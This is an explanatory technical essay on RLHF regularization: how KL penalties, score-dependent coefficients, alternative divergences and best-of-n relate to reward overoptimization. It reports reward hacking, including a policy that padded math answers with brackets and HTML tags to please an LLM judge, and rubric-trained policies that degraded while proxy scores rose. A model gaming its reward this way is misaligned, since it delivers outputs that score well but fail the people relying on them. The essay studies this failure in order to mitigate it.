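# Should constraints weaken or tighten where the proxy reward is highest?

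## What does it mean for a constraint to depend on the proxy score?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a task such as writing a good summary, nobody can write down the score they really want, so developers train on a substitute, called the proxy reward. Because the substitute has flaws, they usually also limit how far training can move the system from a model they already trust. Most methods apply that limit equally to every output. Some vary its strength with the proxy reward, but their designers disagree about whether to loosen or tighten it on the highest-scoring outputs. The choice depends on whether a very high proxy score is evidence of an unusually good output or an unusually large scoring error.

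### The proxy and what it stands in for

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The true reward is what the developers actually want from those outputs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this reward exists but is unavailable during training. The paper considers three kinds of proxy for it: reward models fitted to human preferences, fixed rules that check an answer against a known solution, and language models prompted to act as judges.

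A reward model learns from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better, some 64,000 times over. They then trained a language model to give each summary a single number $r$, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_0))}}$$

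A score gap of 1 means that labelers should prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The scores fit labelers' preferences well but are biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

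Even a flawless copy of the labelers' judgment would be a proxy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which is not the notion of quality they had hoped to teach.

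Because the true reward is unavailable and human labels are expensive, experimenters often substitute a gold reward, a trusted measure that they treat as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxies on those labels. They could then compute both scores for any output at any stage. Such results carry over to people only if small models' errors in approximating a large model roughly resemble reward models' errors in approximating human wishes.

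Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through outputs that nobody wanted. Ackermann and colleagues produced it by training a policy with half a billion parameters on grade-school math problems. A larger language model, which was given the correct answer, judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a constraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while the share of test problems solved peaked early and then fell. The policy had started filling its responses with extra brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge rated highly. A policy three times the size did worse, going from 37.5% of test problems solved before training to 1.9% after.

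Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, and the problem is the proxy itself.

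### The penalty and the reason for it

The trusted starting model is the reference policy, usually the same language model as it stood after supervised training on good examples. The standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback is

$$\text{expected proxy reward} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the first has moved from the second. To estimate it, draw outputs from the policy, work out for each how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference policy (the probability ratio), take the logarithm, and average. The penalty coefficient β sets the price of that movement. At β = 0.1, an output that has become ten times likelier loses 0.23 points of reward, and an output that has become a hundred times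 likelier loses 0.46. The price climbs slowly, so a large enough score can pay for a very large change in probability.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty because their reward model was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. On text unlike those summaries, its score is an extrapolation, and the penalty discourages the policy from producing such text. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same reason a year earlier, along with two more. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, by keeping the policy close to the reference policy.

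How much the penalty helps depends on how bad the proxy is. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues with a language model as the judge, adding the penalty raised the share of problems the larger policy solved from 1.9% to 55.5%. It helped the smaller policy much less, raising its share from 20.7% to 24.2%, averaged over three runs. When they replaced the judge with a far better proxy, a rule that checked the answer itself, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's share from 52.1% to 44.2%.

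The penalty also faces objections of principle. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that the penalty ties the policy to the reference policy's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if training would have made that mixture worse. In one setting where training was already reducing hacks, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

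### Two opposed rules

With a constant β, an output that has become a hundred times more likely loses 0.46 points whether its proxy score is mediocre or the best in the batch. With a score-dependent rule, the penalty for the same increase in likelihood varies with the output's score.

A weakening rule lowers the coefficient as the score rises, on the assumption that a high score marks a good direction that the policy should follow freely. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets the coefficient to $\beta_0 - A$, where $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $A$ is the advantage, an output's score minus the average score for the same prompt under the current policy.

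A tightening rule raises the coefficient as the score rises. The rationale is that errors are most likely to get through selection when the score is high. *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to find buttons and other elements in screenshots, multiplies β by the output's score divided by the maximum score, so an output with half the maximum score gets half the full penalty.

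Both groups present their rule as a protection against reward hacking. The rules rest on opposite guesses about the proxy, but both groups could be right about their own tasks, because different guesses may be correct for different proxies.

Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting the outputs with the highest proxy reward then favors both good outputs and lucky ones, so their gold reward tends to be lower than their proxy reward. But Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average. The top-scoring outputs are therefore worse than their scores suggest, but still better on average than middling ones. To justify tightening the constraint at the highest proxy rewards, one needs errors that grow or change in kind there.

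Other designs base the constraint on something besides the score. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generation, argues that only outputs with a misleading proxy reward need a penalty, and uses disagreement with other reward models to guess which those are. Ziegler and colleagues used an older kind of adaptive β that depends on distance. They set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had moved too little, by at most 2% at a time. At any given moment, every output faced the same β, whatever its score. The word "adaptive" in a method's name therefore doesn't tell us whether the method relaxes the constraint for high scores.

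### Three limits that share a name

So far, "constraint" has meant the penalty for distance from the reference policy. The reference policy usually stays fixed, so the penalty restrains how far the policy moves over a whole training run.

It can also mean a trust region, a limit on how far one training update may move the policy from the version that produced the data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced a widely used training method, includes a variant that does this with a KL penalty. After each update it measures the divergence between the new policy and the previous one, then halves the penalty's coefficient β if the divergence was below two thirds of a target and doubles β if it was above one and a half times the target. This penalty is easy to confuse with the penalty toward the reference policy, because the formulas look similar and both use β. But many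 small updates can still take a policy any distance from where it started. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason, since the limit on updates slows drift from the initial policy without penalizing it.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty for diverging from a reference policy. These long training runs tend to break because the policy being updated doesn't match the version that generated the data, so developers focus on limiting that mismatch instead. Lambert also notes that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. The distance penalty therefore matters most where the proxy is a learned model or a judge.

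The last meaning is a safety limit, as in safe reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers in a separate chapter from human feedback. The designer defines a cost separate from the reward, such as the number of collisions, and requires its expected value to stay below a threshold. This limit does not depend on distance from the reference policy. A policy can move far from the reference policy and stay within the limit, or barely move and exceed it if the reference policy was already unsafe.

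### The coefficient is not the movement

A constant β gives the penalty the same weight for every output, but outputs can still move by different amounts. He et al. compare two outputs that the reference policy produces equally often. Under the best policy for a constant β, the higher-scoring output is likelier by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their proxy rewards. With a gap of 2, the factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. Ziegler et al. used β = 0.1 for news summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a gap of 2 gives a factor of nearly 500 million. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum. In a test task where Ziegler et al. could estimate the optimum, their policy was still clearly below it after two million samples. Training still pushes toward the higher-scoring output, and it pushes equally hard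 whether the score is right or wrong.

In limits on single updates, too, a higher penalty coefficient does not always mean that the policy moves less. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares penalties with and without a weight equal to the absolute size of the advantage. Without the weight, the effective boundary was too tight for tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) with small advantages and too loose for tokens with large ones. Adding the weight improved performance with both divergence measures tested. For above-average tokens, the weight makes the coefficient rise with the advantage, which is formally a tightening rule, but its purpose was only to keep the boundary steady.

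So a constant coefficient already favors high-scoring outputs, and a rule that weakens the constraint as the score rises adds to their advantage. A rule that tightens it mildly only reduces that advantage. For example, if one output's score lead over the rest is three times another's and its coefficient is only a fifth higher, it will still gain more probability. The coefficient has to rise proportionally faster than the lead for the top scorers to gain less probability than the middling ones.

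## How does the penalty's dependence on the score change the best policy?

With a constant β, the odds of a higher-scoring output over a lower-scoring one grow exponentially with the gap between their proxy rewards. We can find how much a score-dependent β changes this by solving for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

### The best policy under a constant penalty

For a single prompt, with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy and $r(y)$ as the proxy reward of output $y$, that objective is

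$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities have to sum to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, handles this with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a price on total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

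Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into one constant $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. With $\lambda = \beta \log Z$, the probability ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

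Here, outputs that score above λ gain probability, those that score below it lose probability, and those that score exactly λ keep the same probability.

Some methods cap the divergence at ε instead of penalizing it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the optimal policy then has the same exponential form, with the coefficient chosen so that the divergence equals ε.

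### Letting the coefficient vary

The obvious way to make β depend on the score is to put $\beta(r(y))$ in front of each logarithmic term. But $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is negative for any output that has become rarer, so a large coefficient there would pay the policy for suppressing the output. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write the divergence in a form that avoids the problem:

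$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \left[\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \pi(y) + \pi_0(y)\right]$$

Each bracket is zero when the output's probability hasn't changed and positive otherwise. The two added terms cancel over the whole sum, so under a constant β nothing changes. With $\beta(r(y))$ in front of each bracket, the derivative condition is $r(y) - \beta(r(y))\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \lambda = 0$, and so

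$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta(r(y))}\right)$$

As before, λ is the score at which an output's probability stays unchanged, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determines its value. A common implementation settles at the same policy. It subtracts $\beta(r)\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from each sampled output's reward and treats the result as a fixed number when computing the update.

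### Three outputs

Suppose the reference policy produces three outputs with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table compares a constant β with a weakening rule and a tightening rule that have the same coefficient for the middle output. The last two columns give the expected true reward when the top output is an exploit with a true reward of −1 and when its true reward is 2. The proxy is right about the other two outputs in both cases.

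| β at scores 0, 1, 2 | Top output's share | KL divergence | True reward, top worth −1 | True reward, top worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6.1% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1.5, 1, 0.5 (weakening) | 20.3% | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 (tightening) | 3.6% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

If the top output is an exploit, the weakening rule does worse than no training, which would keep the reference policy and its reward of 0.08. If the top output is good, the weakening rule earns nearly twice as much reward as the tightening rule.

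The best policy depends on the form of the divergence. If plain logarithmic terms replaced the non-negative ones, the coefficients 1.5, 1 and 0.5 would give the top output a probability of about 44% instead of 20%.

In practice, outputs with the same high score usually include both good answers and exploits. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that under a constant β, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The same holds for any β that depends only on the score. Such a rule can't separate an exploit from a good answer with the same score, so it can only promote or hold back both. In the example, the weakening rule beats β = 1 as long as exploits make up less than about 55% of the outputs that score 2.

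A proxy can look accurate before training and still produce the bad case. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that rarely produces bad outputs and a proxy that scores them above the good output by some margin. If bad outputs start at 1% and the margin is 2 points, they make up more than half of the optimal policy's outputs once a constant β falls below about 0.44, and 97% at β = 0.25. Yet if a bad output is really one point worse than the good one, the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is only 0.09, and a modest sample of typical outputs would hardly reveal the problem.

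### The same thing as a change of reward

The exponent $(r-\lambda)/\beta(r)$ is just a number attached to each output. One could therefore get the same policy from a constant penalty $\beta_0$ by replacing the proxy reward with

$$R(y) = \beta_0\,\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta(r(y))}$$

With $\beta_0 = 1$, the weakening rule turns the scores 0, 1 and 2 into −0.33, 0.51 and 3.01, so the gap between the top two outputs grows from 1 to 2.5. The tightening rule turns the same scores into −0.19, 0.90 and 1.27, so the gap shrinks to 0.37. Weakening the penalty at high scores in effect stretches the top of the reward scale, while tightening it compresses the top. However, λ depends on the reference probabilities as well as the scores, so the same rule for β amounts to a somewhat different reward on each prompt.

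In the experiments reported in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a stronger KL penalty and a lower ceiling on the reward had similar effects. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate.

Compression becomes a hard limit if β is proportional to a non-negative score, $\beta(r) = c\,r$. The exponent is then $(1-\lambda/r)/c$, which never exceeds $1/c$. With $c = 0.5$, no output can become more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times likelier than it was, whatever its score. *GuirlVG* uses a rule of this kind, multiplying β by the output's score divided by the maximum score.

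### Equal budgets

The table above doesn't compare the rules fairly, because the weakening rule moved the policy almost four times as far as the constant penalty did. For a given total KL divergence, the constant penalty always yields the most proxy reward.

The proof takes a few lines. For any policy π, split $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ into $\log(\pi/\pi^*) + \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ and replace the second part with $(r-\lambda)/\beta$. Averaging gives an identity that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses to derive a whole family of such results:

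$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \frac{E_\pi[r]-E_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}$$

If π and $\pi^*$ are equally far from the reference policy, the left side cancels against the middle term on the right, which leaves

$$E_{\pi^*}[r]-E_\pi[r] = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So every other policy with the same budget earns less proxy reward, and the shortfall is β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The argument also works across many prompts if the budget is the average divergence, in which case the best plan is to use the same β for every prompt.

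In the example, the weakening rule and a constant β of about 0.63 both use a budget of 0.47. Scaling the tightening rule's three coefficients down to 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86 gives it the same budget.

| Rule, at a KL divergence of 0.47 | Top output's share | True reward, top worth −1 | True reward, top worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15.3% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Weakening | 20.3% | −0.05 | 0.56 |
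| Tightening | 8.5% | 0.31 | 0.56 |

When the top output really is worth 2, proxy and true reward coincide. This case used to favor the weakening rule, but now the constant penalty earns the most. The weakening rule wins at this budget only if the top output is worth more than about 2.6, which means the proxy would have to score its best output too low. The tightening rule wins whenever the top output is worth less than about 1.6. If good answers worth 2 share the top score with exploits worth −1, their average value falls below that threshold once roughly one in eight top-scoring outputs is an exploit.

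If a paper reports a higher proxy reward from a weakening rule than from a constant penalty, either the rule let the policy move further or it changed how training went, for instance by getting the policy closer to the optimum in a fixed number of steps. Comparing runs with the same baseline coefficient can't show which happened. That requires comparing runs at the same measured divergence, or at least showing that no constant β does as well.

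### How fast the ratio grows

Score-dependent coefficients are one way to change how strongly the policy favors high scores. Another is to replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. Many such measures have the form $\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ for some convex function $f$. For a broad class of them, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the condition for the best policy:

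$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right) = \frac{r(y)-\tau}{\beta}$$

where τ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Inverting $f'$ shows how the probability ratio grows with the score.

The χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in the ratio, has $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$. The ratio is then $1 + (r-\tau)/\beta$, a straight line in the score. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) explains that the policy gives an output zero probability where this line falls below zero. For the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the policy, $f(z) = -\log z$ and the ratio is $\beta/(\tau-r)$, which rises sharply as the score approaches τ.

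The table ranks the possibilities by growth. It also gives the top output's share in the three-output example at β = 1 where the rule has a single β.

| Growth of the ratio with the score | Example of a rule | Top output's share |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | No penalty | 100% |
| Faster than exponential | KL in the opposite direction | 47% |
| Faster than exponential | Weakening rule (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 20% |
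| Exponential | Ordinary KL, constant β | 6.1% |
| Linear | χ² | 2.9% |
| Bounded | Best-of-n with n = 2 | 2.0% |

A weakening rule can also end up in the first row. The coefficient $\beta_0 - A$ used by Fan, Wei and colleagues reaches zero when the advantage $A$ equals the baseline $\beta_0$, and past that point nothing restrains the output. Best-of-n, at the bottom of the table, multiplies an output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of reference outputs it outscores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this formula to bound the method's divergence. The multiplier is at most $n$, and for a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction $q$ of outputs, it is at most $1/q$.

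The same β isn't equally strict under different divergences, so the shares in the table are only illustrative. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes a cleaner comparison by fixing a limit on the divergence and asking how much probability a policy could give to one rare output. If the output's reference probability is δ, the maximum scales with $\sqrt{\delta}$ under χ² and with $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. For a one-in-a-million output and a limit of 1, the maximum is about 0.1% under χ² and 9.5% under KL. The opposite-direction KL would allow about 63%, almost regardless of how rare the output was, because it mainly penalizes making common outputs rarer.

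Huang and colleagues argue that linear growth is the right response to a reward model that learned from the reference policy's outputs. The model's errors on those outputs are a poor guide to its errors on outputs that the new policy makes much more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference policy times $\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$. In the example with the exploit, the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.3. For the weakening rule's policy, the bound is 0.66, and the proxy overstates the policy's reward by 0.61. So the χ² divergence, unlike the KL divergence, measures fairly directly how much harm a hidden error could do.

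These differences are small when the policy has barely moved. As *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) explains, every smooth measure of this kind behaves like χ² when the ratios are close to 1. At β = 20, the top output in the example becomes 1.10 times as likely under KL and 1.09 times as likely under χ². The ranking therefore affects the result of a long training run much more than that of a single small update.

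### The penalty as insurance

There is another way to read the KL penalty, which makes its assumptions about the proxy explicit. Brekelmans and colleagues show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing ordinary reward against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then alters the rewards. The adversary may subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from each output's reward, subject to

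$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

The adversary's most damaging choice is $\Delta(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. It cuts rewards most where the policy has raised probabilities most, and adds reward where the policy has lowered them. Against the best policy, this makes every output's reward exactly λ, so shifting probability between outputs would not raise the policy's average reward. In the example with β = 1, the adversary subtracts 1.80 from the top output's reward and 0.80 from the middle one's, and adds 0.20 to the bottom one's, so all three equal 0.20. The policy earns at least 0.20 on average under any altered reward that the constraint allows.

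The guarantee doesn't cover a proxy that overrates one output and gets the rest right, because the constraint requires the adversary to balance reward cuts with increases. Subtracting β times the logarithm of the sum in the constraint extends the bound to such errors. For an exploit with a score of 2 and a true worth of −1, this lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.20 to 0.02 at β = 1, and to −0.43 at β = 0.5. The actual rewards are higher, at 0.14 and 0.06 respectively, but a small β still leaves the policy poorly protected against a rare, large error.

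When the coefficient depends on the score, the same calculation gives the adversary a penalty of $\beta(e^{\Delta/\beta}-1)$ per unit of reference probability for lowering a reward by Δ. For lowering the top output's reward by 2 points, this penalty is 27 under the weakening rule in the first table, 6.4 under the constant coefficient and 4.2 under the tightening rule. A weakening rule therefore suits someone who thinks large errors are least plausible among the highest scores, and a tightening rule suits someone who thinks the opposite.

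### Where real training departs from the ideal

These results describe the best policy among all possible distributions, but a language model can't represent all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the objective equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. The best policy a limited model can represent is therefore the one that minimizes this divergence.

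Training also tends to stop before the policy reaches the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that this usually keeps the policy near its starting point, even without an explicit penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better performance with no penalty (β = 0). The optimal policy in those runs would put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, but limited training keeps the actual policy from getting there.

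Many algorithms also optimize something other than the objective above. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy that GRPO converges to. With groups of two, the advantage depends only on which output scores higher, not on the size of the gap. They also find that GRPO's penalty acts like the KL divergence in the opposite direction. If $A$ is an output's expected advantage and λ is the policy's average of it, the probability ratio is $1/(1-(A-\lambda)/\beta)$, which grows faster than exponentially.

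That last departure comes from how GRPO estimates the divergence. For each sampled output it computes $\pi_0/\pi - 1 - \log(\pi_0/\pi)$, which on average equals the intended divergence. But training follows the gradient, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating this estimate gives the gradient of the opposite-direction KL. So a developer can log the intended divergence while training penalizes the opposite-direction one.

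A simpler estimate, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, works correctly when subtracted from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that if it is placed in the loss and differentiated, its gradient averages to zero, so it imposes no penalty. This cancellation requires a constant β. If β varies with the score, the term penalizes each output by $\beta(r)$. A rule that lowers β at high scores, implemented this way, would give high-scoring outputs extra reward without pulling the policy toward the reference.

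## Are proxy rewards less reliable at their highest scores?

The case for tightening the constraint at high scores depends on the empirical claim that a proxy overestimates quality by more than usual for the outputs it scores highest. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that train a policy against a proxy for a long time while tracking a better measure of quality. These experiments clearly show that proxies fail under enough optimization pressure, but it is much harder to tell from them where on the score scale the errors occur.

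### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The measurements start in 2022 with Gao and colleagues, who trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger gold model. They optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They measured how far the policy moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n that divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so n = 1,000 gives a $d$ of about 2.4.

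In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With the initial policy's reward set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$. It has lost all its gains by $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses all its gains when the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

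Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their decline was gentler. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty and varied its strength. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as expected from the equal-budget argument in the previous section. It didn't raise the gold reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

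### The same shape with other proxies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so the policy's probability ratios serve as an implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarization, using three policy sizes, seven penalty coefficients and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement-learning formula above fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Under loose constraints, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. However, the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

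More recent work uses rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one for each response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used the stronger judge's score as the gold reward. The table gives the gold scores, in percent, for ordinary training.

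| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The largest policy's science score ended at about 46. On the medical benchmark, its gold score peaked around step 240, while the proxy judge's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias in a judge would shift all its scores up or down, but it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose. The late responses were also visibly worse, with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science all of them hit the length limit. When the researchers dropped a random half of the criteria at each training step, the 8-billion-parameter policy's peaks barely changed, but its late averages rose by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, presumably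 because no single shortcut raised the reward at every step.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three frontier models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Gains in proxy reward late in training were therefore much less reliable than early gains under the weak judge, but about as reliable under the strong one.

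Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor guide to how well it would work as a training signal. They trained small judges to imitate a large gold judge. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on an Elo scale and fell to 501 by step 460. With a far less accurate off-the-shelf judge of the same size, the rating was 542 at that step. The reasoning and direct judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the lower peaks.

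### Picking winners on a noisy score

Part of the gap between proxy and gold rewards would appear even if the proxy were equally reliable at every score, because picking the highest scores on a noisy proxy favors outputs it overrates by chance as well as good ones. Researchers call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts how they have found it in auctions and in managers' decisions, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it in experiments that compare just two treatments.

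Suppose the gold reward of the reference policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds independent normal noise of the same size to every output. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

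The shortfall keeps growing even though the noise is no worse for high scorers than for anyone else. If the gold reward has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise has variance $\tau^2$ and both have mean zero, the identity that Gao and colleagues prove for this case is

$$E[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

In the example the fraction is one half. An extra point of proxy reward corresponds to an extra half point of expected gold reward whether the score is 1 or 5, and the gold reward is equally uncertain at both scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. In that sense the proxy is just as reliable at the top as in the middle. The right correction is to halve every score. Halving all the rewards at a fixed β gives the same policy as keeping them and doubling β, so this kind of error calls for a larger constant penalty and gives no reason to tighten the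 constraint on high scorers in particular.

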